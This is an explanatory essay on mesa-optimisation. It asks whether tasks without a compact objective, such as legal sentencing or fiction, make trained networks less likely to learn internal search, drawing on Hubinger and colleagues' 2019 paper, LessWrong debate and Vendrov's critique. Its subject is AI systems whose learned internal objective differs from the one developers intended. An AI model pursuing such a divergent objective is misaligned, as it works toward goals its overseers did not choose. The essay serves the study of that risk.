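# Does the lack of a compact objective make learned internal optimisation less likely?

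## What internal search is and why it needs a criterion

A learned optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that solves its task by searching. While it runs, it generates several candidate answers or plans, scores each against an internal objective, and outputs the one with the best score. AI safety researchers became interested in such models because the internal objective comes from training rather than from a programmer, and it can differ from what the programmers wanted. Which tasks lead training to produce learned optimisers is an open question, but it seems to matter whether the task has a compact objective. This is a criterion with a short description that a system can compute while it runs, from the information it has at that moment. Checkmate is such a criterion, but nobody has found one for whether a detective story is good.

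### Training and the objectives involved

A neural network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Programmers choose a rule for scoring the network's output and a procedure that changes the parameters to improve the score, rather than setting the parameters by hand. The usual procedure, gradient descent, runs the network on some examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The procedure is the base optimiser, and the scoring rule is the base objective. A score that measures error, so that lower is better, is called a loss.

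*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Most of the later debate relies on this definition. Gradient descent meets it, since it searches through parameter settings and its code contains the loss. So does a planning program that compares routes by length. A bottle cap does not, because a person searched through possible designs to produce it and the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of image classifiers, which training has optimised for low error but which generally do no optimising themselves.

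The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so observing the system's behaviour does not settle whether it meets the definition. Any behaviour maximises some made-up objective, such as one that awards 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Knowing this is useless, so Hubinger and colleagues look for an objective that the system uses in computing its output.

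Gradient descent can in principle produce a network that runs a search of its own, so that both the training process and the network are optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (they give "mesa" as Greek for "below") and the criterion it searches by the mesa-objective. Plainer terms are learned optimiser and internal objective. The LessWrong forum's entry *Mesa-Optimization* uses natural selection as an example. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, and it has produced human beings, who are themselves optimisers but often pursue ends other than reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues also make the comparison with evolution, and add that plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand. They call the analogy evocative but say it would not survive intense scrutiny.

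The dispute is about networks that were given no search procedure but learned one because it improved their score in training. TreeQN, an agent that looks ahead through a tree of predicted states, falls outside the dispute because its designers built the tree into the network.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimiser". *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts a messy stack of heuristics with search-like abilities rather than the clean tree search that the strict definition suggests. The strict definition is still the right place to begin, because the dispute is about objectives and it is unclear whether a system that meets only a looser definition must have one.

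### Generator, prediction, evaluator

A program can find its way through a maze by search. At each junction, a generator lists the possible steps, such as left, right and straight on. The program then predicts where each step would lead, using a map or a learned model of the maze. An evaluator gives each predicted position a score, for instance the negative of the remaining distance to the exit. The program takes the step with the highest score and repeats the process at the next junction. A more thorough program predicts and evaluates several steps ahead before it moves.

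In symbols, let x be the situation, C(x) the set of candidates that the generator supplies, M(x, c) the predicted result of candidate c, and V the evaluator. The search returns

c* = the c in C(x) for which V(M(x, c)) is highest.

These parts have long been familiar in artificial intelligence. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed the features that make a problem well structured. The first is "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution", together with a mechanical way of applying it. The list also includes a representation of the moves open to the solver and an accurate account of what each move does in the world.

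Some searches need almost no prediction. A program looking for a proof can pass each finished attempt to a proof checker, which inspects the attempt itself. The generator can also be very crude, since random guessing eventually finds the answer if the space is small and the test is reliable. But without an evaluator, the search has only a list of options and their predicted outcomes, with no reason to prefer one option to another.

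Generating alternatives does not improve a network's training score until something in the network can rank them. Suppose a generator produces a good answer one time in ten, each time independently. A system that generates twenty answers and can tell good from bad will have at least one good answer to choose with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If it instead chooses by a rule unconnected with quality, such as taking the first answer or picking one at random, it ends up with a good answer 10% of the time, the same as if it had generated only one.

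A system can do well without an evaluator if its generator is good enough. Someone who knows algebra can solve 7x + 3 = 2x + 18 without trying numbers in turn, by subtracting 2x and 3 from both sides and dividing by 5 to get x = 3. The test is built into the steps, so the method never produces a wrong candidate. Training can do something similar on a far larger scale. The base optimiser adjusts the network over a very large number of scored outputs, and the result can be an amortised policy, which maps inputs directly to answers. This policy compares no candidates at run time because the base optimiser did the selection during training. Such a system may perform very well, but it is not searching, and on the strict definition it is not an optimiser.

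A search also doesn't need an exact evaluator. As Simon observed, "best move" in chess has a clear meaning in principle, but no program can play out every continuation, so programs maximise an approximate evaluation function. The move with the highest value can be far from the move that wins. Any search guided by an approximation has this weakness, because it finds whatever scores well on the approximation.

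### Three properties that are easy to confuse

People describe designing houses, judging legal cases and writing fiction as tasks "without a clear objective". The phrase can mean at least three things, and an argument that switches between them unannounced will go wrong.

Specification difficulty is people's inability to write down what counts as a good answer. In Simon's example, an architect starts designing a house without a definite criterion for testing a proposed design, let alone a mechanical process for applying one. The architect can still judge a design without a written standard, by looking at a model of the building and noticing relations among its parts that the plans did not reveal.

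Description length is a property of the criterion itself: the length of the shortest program that applies it correctly. It often goes together with specification difficulty, but a short criterion can be hard to specify, and a long one can already be written down. English speakers wince at "a leather brown old bag", and most of them could not say why, although a one-line rule of thumb (age before colour before material) covers the case. Legislators have written down the standard for a correct tax return, and it fills volumes. Anyone can show that a criterion is short by producing a short program for it, but no general method exists for proving that a criterion has no short program. It is therefore safe to say that nobody has found a compact objective for fiction, but the claim that none exists is a guess, though a reasonable one.

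Search difficulty is the need to try many candidates before finding a good one, even when the criterion is known. Formal proof is the classic example. A mechanical checker can verify each attempt, but Simon noted that the theorem provers of his day usually failed on difficult theorems because the search spaces were enormous.

In the 2019 online discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, one reader proposed a game that isolates search difficulty almost perfectly. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any string into a string of 256 bits, called its hash. Designers of such functions aim to make a small change in the input alter about half of the output bits, so that the only practical way to learn the result is to compute it. The game starts with an empty string, and on each turn a player adds the letter A or B to the end, then replaces the string with the hash of the result. After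 ten turns, player 1 wins if the first bit is 1. The reader offered the game as a task on which learned heuristics could not replace a tree search, and added a one-player version that starts from a random string.

The random start prevents any network of realistic size from memorising the right moves. If the game began from an empty string, ten turns with two options each would give only 1,023 positions in which anyone has to move, and a network could memorise the right letter for every one. The one-player game is also quite easy to win, because about half of all sequences win. A player who can compute the hash needs two tries on average, and a player who cannot still wins half the time. A stricter rule would make the search much harder while barely lengthening the criterion. If winning a thirty-turn game required the first twenty bits to be 1, a player would need about a million tries (2^20),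 but the description of the criterion would grow by only a few characters.

Another participant in the discussion came to think that a network might reach some accuracy here without search. *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds* (2019) gives a rough idea of how much. It trained small networks to recover the input of hash functions reduced to a few rounds of scrambling. On SHA-256 with one round instead of the full 64, the network got about 6 bits wrong on average, compared with about 32 for random guessing. For MD5, an older hash function, the network's relative advantage over guessing shrank quickly as rounds increased: 5.5 wrong bits against 16 for one round, 17.5 against 32 for two, and 53 against 64 for four. These results suggest that learned shortcuts stop working long before the full function, but they don't settle the question, because recovering an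 input is a different task from choosing a letter and larger networks might do better.

Crossing the length of the criterion with the need for search gives four kinds of task.

| | A direct answer suffices | Search needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short criterion | Tic-tac-toe: three in a row wins, and simple rules give perfect play | The SHA-256 string game from a random start: the first bit must be 1, and no known rule picks the letters |
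| Long criterion | Judging whether a sentence sounds natural: a fluent speaker answers at once | Plotting a detective story: the solution must surprise and the clues must have pointed to it |

Hubinger and colleagues use tic-tac-toe as an example of a task for which training does not need to produce a learned optimiser. A program could search the game exhaustively, but it would gain nothing by doing so. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical also needs no search, because the only candidate answers are yes and no. All the difficulty is in the standard, which is the usage of a whole community of speakers. Reference grammars of English run to well over a thousand pages and still leave cases out.

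The detective story is the disputed case in the table. Human writers do seem to search: they try a culprit, find that the alibi in the third chapter rules him out, and try another. It is disputed whether a network has to work this way too, or can go straight from a request to a plot, as a fluent speaker judges a sentence without searching. The table's divisions are also not sharp. Simon argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, because how definite a problem is depends partly on the solver's power. Likewise, a player with a large enough memory can play any finite game without search.

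### Why a short loss function is not yet a compact objective

Programmers must write down a base objective before they can train a system, and this objective is often very short. But a short base objective does not imply that the trained system itself has a compact objective, as language models illustrate.

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. In *train_gpt2.py*, a reference program for training GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each training example is a stretch of text paired with the same text shifted along by one token. For every position the program therefore has both the model's prediction and the token that really came next. A single line of code computes the loss, which for one position is

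loss = −log q(y | x),

where x is the text so far, y the actual next token, and q(y | x) the probability that the model gave it. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it a quarter has a loss of 1.39.

That line can be short because y, the actual next token, is supplied. In training, y is available because the text already exists. When the finished model writes something new, there is no next token yet to compare with, so the program sets the loss to "None", draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The newer version that *Porting nanochat to Transformers* walks through also computes a loss only if someone supplies the targets.

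To search for outputs with a low loss, the network would have to compute the loss itself, using its own estimate in place of the missing token. Let p(y | x) be its best estimate of how likely each continuation is. The expected loss of a prediction q is then −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x), summed over all possible tokens. By Gibbs' inequality, this is lowest when q equals p. The evaluator would therefore already have to contain the prediction that the search was meant to find, so searching would add nothing. Although the loss can be written in one line, evaluating it this way requires all the content in p.

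*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* points out that the two objectives differ in type, since the base objective scores whole systems and an internal objective scores candidates within one system. The essay concludes that one cannot say in general what it would mean for the two to agree. A reply beneath the essay suggests a way to compare them. Training usually scores a system s by averaging over task instances, so one can write the base objective as f(s) = E[u(x, s(x))], where u scores the single output s(x) on the single instance x, and then compare u with whatever the internal search maximises. This seems right for objectives of that form, but in next-token training u also needs the recorded answer y, so it becomes u(x, y, s(x)), and the finished model never sees y. Ratings by people raise the same problem, because "use the score that the reader gave"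 is a very short rule, but the model cannot apply it without a reader inside it.

In the hash game, by contrast, anyone who has the string and a proposed sequence of letters can compute the first bit, during training or after it. The rule that scores the game in training could therefore also serve as the criterion of an internal search. An objective is compact only if a short program can compute the score from the input and a candidate alone. Training on a compact objective does not by itself put the criterion inside the network. As Hubinger and colleagues stress, the output no longer depends on the base objective once training is over, and a learned optimiser can use only what training has built into its parameters.

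Two arguments, largely reconstructed from the 2019 paper and the discussion that followed it, divide opinion on harder tasks. The first is that tasks whose standard nobody can specify, such as legal rulings or fiction, are especially likely to produce learned optimisers, because matching human judgment may require an internal process that weighs options as people do. The second is that a search needs an evaluator, so the lack of a compact objective should make internal search less likely, or else leave the system searching with a learned stand-in that can be wrong.

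## The case that hard-to-specify tasks favour learned optimisers

The claim that legal rulings and fiction favour learned optimisers comes from a few sentences in an online discussion. In 2019 Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of their paper about which tasks and training methods make learned optimisers more likely. It suggests that a system might be able to predict human behaviour only by running something like human judgment itself, with "internal motives" behind its choices. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments whether this example assumed that the base objective was to predict human behaviour, since it would then not apply to most objectives. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, agreed that it probably doesn't apply to most, but said it becomes more probable the closer a task is to "something distinctly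 human" (the reply is listed in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). He gave judgments in criminal cases and the writing of fiction as two plausible examples, and called the whole idea "a pretty speculative argument, even for this sequence".

Mikulik's reason was closeness to human reasoning. He did not mention that nobody can write down the standard for a good ruling or a good story. Tasks close to human reasoning often lack a compact objective too, but not always. Predicting a club chess player's next move is close to human reasoning, although checkmate has a short definition. Nobody knows a short rule for predicting from a molecule's structure whether it will poison fish, yet that task has nothing to do with human reasoning.

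### From unwritten rules to a general problem-solver

No author seems to have set out the broader argument that a task favours learned optimisers because nobody can specify it, so the version below is a reconstruction.

Nobody can write simple rules for sentencing burglars, as they can for tic-tac-toe. Each case also combines facts in a new way, so a network can't rely on stored answers. A network that matches judges on new cases must therefore have learned some general method of working out an answer. The obvious method is to generate options and evaluate them, as judges apparently do when they compare what different sentences would achieve. A network that did this would be a learned optimiser.

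Hubinger proposed a more precise version of the "must" in an exchange with Mikulik about networks that learn while they run. Suppose that every reasonably fast algorithm that comes close to π*, the best possible policy for a task, has to perform some operation f. A trained network that comes close to π* then has to perform f itself. Gradient descent can't replace that step, because it adjusts the network for a given situation only after the network has acted. Mikulik accepted the reasoning, provided that something rules out a lookup table filled in during training. Hubinger gave the example of language modelling, where a model has to learn from the prompt what a person is trying to do, and then do it, in order to predict what the person will write next. Mikulik agreed that this would hold for really impressive feats, such as proving new theorems from definitions the model had never seen.

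Hubinger's argument works for any operation f, but it is hard to show which operations a task requires. In the SHA-256 string game, f would be hashing different sequences of letters, and quite plausibly no fast algorithm avoids this. For criminal sentencing, f would have to be comparing possible sentences against a standard. Nobody has shown that every fast algorithm for good sentencing does this, and the fact that people can't write down the standard is little evidence that every such algorithm does.

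Shah made a related argument that does not depend on any particular operation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a 2019 interview, he guessed there was about a 70% chance that artificial general intelligence would be a mesa-optimiser if it arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques. He reasoned that gradient descent is simple and inefficient, so sophisticated learning would require it to produce a learned optimiser that does the learning. He expected developers to train such a system on a huge variety of tasks. This argument favours learned optimisers wherever a weak training method is applied to a demanding set of tasks, whether or not anyone can specify the tasks.

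The reconstructed argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can write the rules" to "no set of learned rules will do". Nobody can write rules that tell cats from dogs in photographs, so programmers train networks to do it, but Hubinger and colleagues note that the resulting classifiers generally do no optimising. Training can put an enormous number of heuristics into a network without anyone stating them, so the fact that a task is hard to specify is not, on its own, a reason to expect search. The argument must also rely on some other property of the task, and the 2019 paper discusses three: how far search compresses the policy, how much modelling people helps with the task, and how diverse the task's instances are.

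### Compression of complex policies

A description of everything a policy does can be far longer than a description of how it works. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives a maze as input and must output a path from start to finish. To put numbers on their example, suppose training uses only one maze, whose route involves 10,000 choices between left, right and straight on. If the turns follow no pattern, storing the route takes about 16,000 bits (10,000 × log₂ 3). A routine that finds a path through any maze fits into a few hundred characters of code, or a few thousand bits, because it receives the maze as input and need not store it. A training process that strongly favours short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes, even though it used only one.

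Real training processes are somewhat biased towards simplicity. Programmers often penalise large parameters or make parts of a network share them. Networks also tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty, and a network of fixed size can store only limited detail. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, training will favour compressed policies. They count a learned optimiser as one because the network stores a way to search for the right action instead of storing the action for each situation. A learned optimiser may also need less information in advance about which features of a situation matter, since it can find them out while it runs.

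In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger explained why he put so much weight on simplicity. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had objected that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that a network with an internal search and a network with a bundle of heuristics can behave identically on all the training data, so other biases in the training process must determine which of the two it produces. He expected search to do well because it is a relatively simple procedure and generalises well. The argument is sound if the data leave the choice open, but the comparison then depends on how simple the whole searching system is, including the criterion by which it searches.

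Compression helps most where the details vary widely and one method works for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues' examples are Go, chess and shogi, in which a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works across a vast number of positions. A classifier trained on random noise is at the other extreme, because no method predicts the labels and the network can only memorise them. In a separate comment, Mikulik expected that the more complicated a policy a task requires, the more the system would need some kind of search, but he wasn't sure that experience supported this. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, seemed to do well in fairly complex settings although their designers had built no explicit search into them. He left open whether they had learned to search.

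At first sight criminal sentencing looks like a good candidate for compression. A table of every combination of facts with the right sentence for each would be hopelessly long, whereas "consider the available sentences and choose the most fitting" takes one line. But the line is short only because it leaves "fitting" unexplained. A network that searches has to contain the evaluator as well as the search routine, so the saving is

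length of the direct policy − (length of the search routine + length of the evaluator).

In the maze, the evaluator only has to recognise the exit, so using search saves nearly the whole length of the stored route. In sentencing, the evaluator may take up most of the space a direct policy would, so the saving could be small or negative.

Even a large saving in program length may not be enough to favour a learned optimiser, for two reasons. First, search shortens the program by using more computation on each answer, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on running time to work against learned optimisers. Second, gradient descent must be able to reach the shorter program through small changes, nearly all of which improve the score. A search routine may bring no benefit until a good part of it is in place, in which case training could miss it however short it is.

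### Two senses of human modelling

The passage that prompted Shah's question contains two different ideas, as Mikulik complained in the same thread. They are easiest to see in a network that learns to predict the sentences a particular judge will hand down.

On one reading, the network predicts the judge as something external. It represents the judge's aims and options, works out which option best serves those aims, and outputs that option as its prediction. Since people often act as optimisers, a network that reasons about them has to reason about optimisation, and Hubinger and colleagues think it could probably reuse the same machinery for its own optimisation. The argument applies to any task with people in the environment, such as driving a car or negotiating a price, because predicting what people will do helps there too.

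A commenter beneath *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* tested the reuse claim by replacing "optimisation" with other words. A system that can reason about photosynthesis cannot necessarily photosynthesise. The claim is more plausible for arithmetic, although the machinery for reasoning abstractly about arithmetic is probably different from the machinery for doing a particular sum. The commenter allowed that optimisation might be an exception because it is so general. That seems partly right, because a network that predicts a chess player's moves by calculating the best ones could also play them. But a network can also predict people from regularities in their behaviour. A formula based on the offence and the defendant's record might predict a fair share of a judge's sentences without representing the judge's reasoning, and it would contain no optimisation to reuse.

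Another objection in the thread was that a network of this kind contains an optimiser without being one, because another part of the network controls when the optimising machinery runs and what it is used for. The reply was that if the machinery is entirely internal and learned, the network can use it for prediction or for its own choices. The distinction still matters on the strict definition, because a network that simulates a judge choosing among sentences searches internally, but it searches for what it predicts the judge wants and may use the result only as a forecast.

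On the other reading, which Mikulik thought the phrase about "internal motives" expressed, the network itself becomes a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, rather than representing the judge as an external object. It does so because this is a good way to produce the outputs of human-like reasoning. Such a network would weigh the sentences for itself. Mikulik had this reading in mind when he offered rulings and fiction as plausible cases, and it is the closest anyone in the exchange came to claiming that hard-to-specify tasks favour learned optimisers.

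Mikulik and Hubinger themselves raised two uncertainties that weaken this argument. Mikulik said he did not know how likely it is that the best way to approximate human-like reasoning is to carry it out. He also called the resulting network a learned optimiser only to the degree that a human-like reasoner is one. When he later asked Hubinger what counted as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger kept the strict definition and was not sure that humans met it, though he thought they probably did, as "fairly non-central" examples. A faithful copy of a judge's thinking would then be a marginal case of a learned optimiser at best.

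Modelling people can matter even when the task doesn't mention them. Hubinger and colleagues observe that when people have produced the training data, a model of people may give a very good starting guess about what the data will contain. Such data includes novels, court opinions and most of the text used to train language models. The observation widens the range of tasks that reward modelling people, but it doesn't establish whether the model of people includes a search.

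### The diversity model

Hubinger and colleagues' most explicit argument concerns environments whose instances differ widely. They measure optimisation power in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. Ten bits narrow the set to about one policy in a thousand, and twenty-eight bits to about one in 268 million. One participant in the discussion asked how many halvings a run of gradient descent performs. Someone replied that one could take the fraction of all parameter settings that score at least as well as the trained network and count the halvings needed to reach that fraction, but admitted that this doesn't strictly work for the sizes of continuous spaces.

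Hubinger and colleagues assume that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits of optimisation. These can come from the base optimiser, which tunes the network in advance, or from the network itself, which searches at run time. Tuning has to cover every instance the network might face, but a search only has to handle the current one.

Suppose that an environment has N different instances and that each requires a completely distinct policy. Let P be the total optimisation power of training, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the power that the network applies by searching in each instance, and f(x) the part of P that training must spend to build a network capable of it. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning and has to be divided among the N instances. Each instance therefore receives

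(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total as large as possible, with f(x) no larger than P.

To see how this works, let P = 1,000 and let each bit of run-time search cost training 10 bits, so that f(x) = 10x. With N = 100 and no search, every instance gets 1,000/100 = 10 bits. With x = 20, building the search costs 200, the remaining 800 gives each instance 8 bits of tuning, and the search adds 20, which makes 28. The same calculation for other values gives these totals:

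| Number of instances N | No search (x = 0) | Some search (x = 20) | All of P spent on search (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 | 100 |

The switch comes at N = 10. With f(x) = 10x, the total equals P/N + x(1 − 10/N), so each extra bit of search adds 1 − 10/N, which is negative when N is below 10 and positive above it. Because f is linear, the total is highest with either no search or as much as possible, and Hubinger and colleagues note that the network's limited computing power will cap x in practice. If each further bit of search uses more of P than the last, the best x is where f′(x) = N. With f(x) = x², this gives x = N/2, so the best amount of search grows steadily with diversity until P runs out.

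As N goes to infinity with x fixed, the tuning term approaches zero, leaving only x. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and the comments on their post focused on two of them.

A good practical search procedure uses knowledge of its subject, so training has to supply different knowledge in different environments. For instance, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula is hard in general but easy if no clause has more than two terms, and finding the longest path through a network is easy if the network has no loops. The first draft of the post instead assumed that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere, and therefore that f does not depend on the environment. A commenter called this "blatantly false" unless the only optimisers were things like AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable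 environment and that no real computer could run.

A co-author of the paper replied that the difficulty of building an optimiser certainly varies, but that environments probably differ mostly in how much optimisation they need. The footnote was then softened from "independent" to "relatively independent". The exchange ended with the commenter still holding the opposite intuition "quite strongly".

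This disagreement can reverse the model's result. Suppose the environment with a hundred instances is so irregular that each bit of search takes 150 bits of training instead of 10. A search with x = 5 then uses 750 bits, which leaves 2.5 bits of tuning per instance. The total is 7.5 bits per instance, less than the 10 available without search. Diversity favours search only if N grows faster than the number of training bits needed for each bit of search. f(x) also includes the training bits needed for the evaluator, which may be few for mazes and many for stories.

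The other disputed assumption is that each instance needs a completely distinct policy. A commenter pointed to GPT-2, which did well on many tasks with a single prediction policy, and suggested that adding tasks might make training more worthwhile rather than less. If the hundred instances fall into five groups that share a policy, then N is effectively 5, which is too low to justify search that takes 10 units of optimisation power. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, since an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. Burglary cases differ in their facts, but courts try to apply the same considerations to all of them, so it isn't obvious whether a thousand cases make N a thousand or closer to one.

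The two sides also argued about board games. Hubinger and colleagues held that tuning alone does not scale in chess, as the best programs of 2019 used a hand-built tree search. A commenter expected AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, to play very well without its tree search and to keep improving with a larger network. An author put it at International Master level without the search, "very good but not superhuman", and suspected that the network already did some searching internally. Neither cited a measurement. The commenter added that AlphaZero has a perfect simulator because it has the rules of the game, and that search generalises well only if the system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. A system can determine all three in chess, but when asked for a short story it can't accurately determine how good the result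 would be.

### Which of these arguments needs a missing objective

The diversity argument applies equally when the objective is compact. The random-start string game has 2^256 possible openings, and knowing which letters win from one opening is not known to help with another, yet the criterion can be stated in one sentence. Lacking a compact objective doesn't make a task diverse, either. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid learned optimisers by training many narrow systems instead of one general one. A network that only sentences first-time shoplifters would be narrow in this way. Under the model, its training would do little to favour search, even though the standard for its decisions would be no easier to write down than a general court's.

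The compression argument for learned optimisers is stronger when the task has a compact objective. Mazes, chess, Go and shogi all have short criteria for success, which is a large part of why search describes a good policy so briefly. When the criterion is long, the evaluator has to encode it, which uses up part of the saving. Search can still be the shorter description if the task is varied enough, but its advantage then comes from the variety, not from the lack of a compact objective.

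A missing objective contributes to only one of the three, human modelling, and does so indirectly. If a program could score legal rulings, developers could train a network against it without using human rulings. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won. No such program exists for rulings or stories, so developers have to use what people have written or how people have rated the results. The base objective then rewards agreement with people, and one way to score well on it is to reproduce human deliberation.

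In the best version of the case, therefore, developers who lack a compact objective train a network on human data, the network learns to imitate people, and imitation leads it to search internally. The first step describes common practice. The last holds only if people reach their answers by comparing options and a network can't reproduce those answers by a method that takes less computation. An experienced judge may recognise the right sentence for a routine burglary at once, without comparing options, and a network that imitated the judge perfectly would not need to compare them either.

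## The case that lacking a compact objective makes internal search less likely

A network that searches needs a way to score candidates, and when the standard for a good answer has no short description, the scoring part will be large. It may then be easier for training to produce a network that answers directly, without searching. If so, a learned optimiser is less likely to appear in domains such as legal rulings and fiction.

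The argument below is a reconstruction, like the one it opposes, but two authors come close to stating it. In a 2019 issue of his Alignment Newsletter, Shah described a pattern in Hubinger and colleagues' paper that any property that makes training more likely to find heuristics makes a learned optimiser less likely. He did not say whether the lack of a compact objective is such a property. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) quotes John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, arguing that a trained network is probably not a spread of situation-specific responses, "insofar as" such a spread is much less compact than a search with simple objectives. That condition may fail if a task's objective isn't simple.

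Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. A network that searches internally must contain an evaluator, along with a search procedure and a generator of candidates.
2. If the task has no compact objective, any evaluator good enough to make the search worthwhile has a long description.
3. The direct policy for such a task does not grow in length by as much as the evaluator does.
4. Among networks that perform equally well in training, gradient descent tends to produce those with shorter descriptions.
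5. Therefore, other things being equal, training is less likely to produce internal search if the task has no compact objective.

The first premise follows from the strict definition of a learned optimiser. Hubinger said on AXRP that the criterion a search uses to select becomes "an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into satisfying it. The other premises are all open to dispute.

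### How long the evaluator can be

Let P be the length of the direct policy, S the length of the search procedure, G the length of the generator (including whatever predicts the results of each candidate) and E the length of the evaluator. Search is the shorter program only if

S + G + E < P.

Suppose, for illustration, the direct policy takes 1,000 units, the search procedure 50 and the generator 150. Search then takes fewer units in total only if the evaluator (E) takes fewer than 800.

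| Evaluator | E | Whole search | Compared with the direct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for checkmate | 10 | 210 | 790 shorter |
| A long written standard | 600 | 800 | 200 shorter |
| A standard of good judgement | 900 | 1,100 | 100 longer |

The rule for checkmate is short because the generator already contains the legal moves. The evaluator only has to add that an enemy piece attacks the king and no legal move ends the attack. A standard for good sentencing has to cover the harm done, the offender's record and remorse, sentences in similar cases, the danger to the public, and how much weight to give each.

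Even in chess, the short rule for checkmate is often not enough to evaluate positions. It is enough for a mate-in-two puzzle, where a program can play out every line to the end. In a full game, as Simon observed, the program must score unfinished positions, and a good approximate evaluator can be far longer than the checkmate rule. The comparison therefore depends on the evaluator that the network can run.

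The third premise is also less secure than it looks, because a complicated standard usually makes the direct policy longer too. If a direct policy for sentencing took 3,000 units instead of 1,000, a search that took 1,100 units, including 900 for the evaluator, would be 1,900 units shorter. Whether search is shorter therefore depends on the length of the direct policy as well as the length of the evaluator.

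There is also a limit to how badly search can do on this measure. One can always build an evaluator that works out the direct policy's answer and gives full marks to the candidate that matches it. A search with this evaluator would be pointless, but it shows that E never needs to exceed P by more than a few units. With P at 1,000, search is at worst about 200 units longer than the direct policy, whereas the checkmate rule makes it 790 shorter. A missing compact objective takes away a large advantage and leaves a fairly small handicap. (The handicap may shrink further if the evaluator and the policy share parts.)

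### Options, consequences and value

Hubinger and colleagues expected search partly because of program length and partly because they thought search would cope well with new situations. A commenter replied that coping well requires accurate knowledge of one's options, their consequences and their value, and found it "extremely unclear" whether a learned optimiser would have all three.

Tasks differ in which of these requirements they fail. A StarCraft II player knows which commands are available but sees only part of the map, so their consequences are uncertain. A judge can usually read the available sentences in a statute, but has to guess whether a burglar will reoffend and then decide how much that should matter. A short story leaves little to predict, because the finished text is what readers judge, so nearly all the difficulty is in assigning it a value. Lacking a compact objective therefore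 undermines search in fiction, while in StarCraft II, where the winner is clear, search is difficult because consequences are uncertain.

The commenter also wondered how well AlphaZero would play if it had to learn the rules of its games. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of chess, Go and shogi and matched AlphaZero's play, although its designers built in the search. A system can thus learn to predict consequences well enough for search to be useful. However, the result of each game gave MuZero an unambiguous score to learn from.

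A poor evaluator can waste most of the effort that goes into a search. The earlier generator produces a good answer one time in ten. With twenty candidates and a perfect evaluator, the system succeeds about 88% of the time. If the evaluator instead approves 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, then out of every 100 candidates it approves 7 good ones and 27 bad ones. A system that outputs an approved answer at random therefore succeeds about 21% of the time (7/34). It generates twenty times as many answers to roughly double its success rate, and a somewhat better generator might do as well in one attempt.

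A parent in the same discussion offered a child's logic puzzles as an example of search. The child began each new game by trial and error, with much backtracking, then came to recognise solutions early and sometimes at once. When the levels became harder, the trial and error returned. The reply was that simulating moves does look like search, but it requires a good model of the system, which one usually lacks. The child also got a clearer signal of when a trial had worked than someone learning to write stories gets.

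### What it costs to compare candidates

Vendrov's own objection to internal search is about running time, and it applies even when the objective is compact. In their compression argument, Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned optimiser as a short program that replaces a long policy. Vendrov answers that program length doesn't measure how much computation the program uses. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, and its criterion is very compact. But a list of ten different items has 3,628,800 possible orders, so bogosort needs that many shuffles on average, while a routine that inserts each item into its place needs at most 45 comparisons.

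Vendrov says people write short programs because programmers' time costs more than computer time. Gradient descent works under different constraints, which he illustrates with a network limited to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training then optimises the parameters to give the best approximate answer within those limits. He expects the result to look less like search than many people assume, and suggests that it "might well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

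His budget comes to 5 billion multiply-adds. A direct policy can use all of them on one answer, while a search over twenty candidates has only 250 million to generate and judge each one. The computation used on rejected candidates could have gone into a better policy. The network is also limited in how many steps it can run in sequence. If judging a candidate takes ten steps, and each new candidate depends on the last judgement, the network can try no more than five.

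Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted much of this in 2019. They expected a penalty on running time to work against learned optimisers. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem, or the one with the fewest layers, can never be a learned optimiser, though they called this speculative. Vendrov goes further, holding that the fixed budget of modern networks already matters more than any preference for short programs.

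He allows for exceptions in domains with few regularities that a network could exploit, and gives the example of an agent navigating randomised mazes. Without shortcuts, the network has little or no better use for its computation than search, so even a weak preference for simple programs might be enough to make it learn search. The SHA-256 string game from a random start seems to be another such domain.

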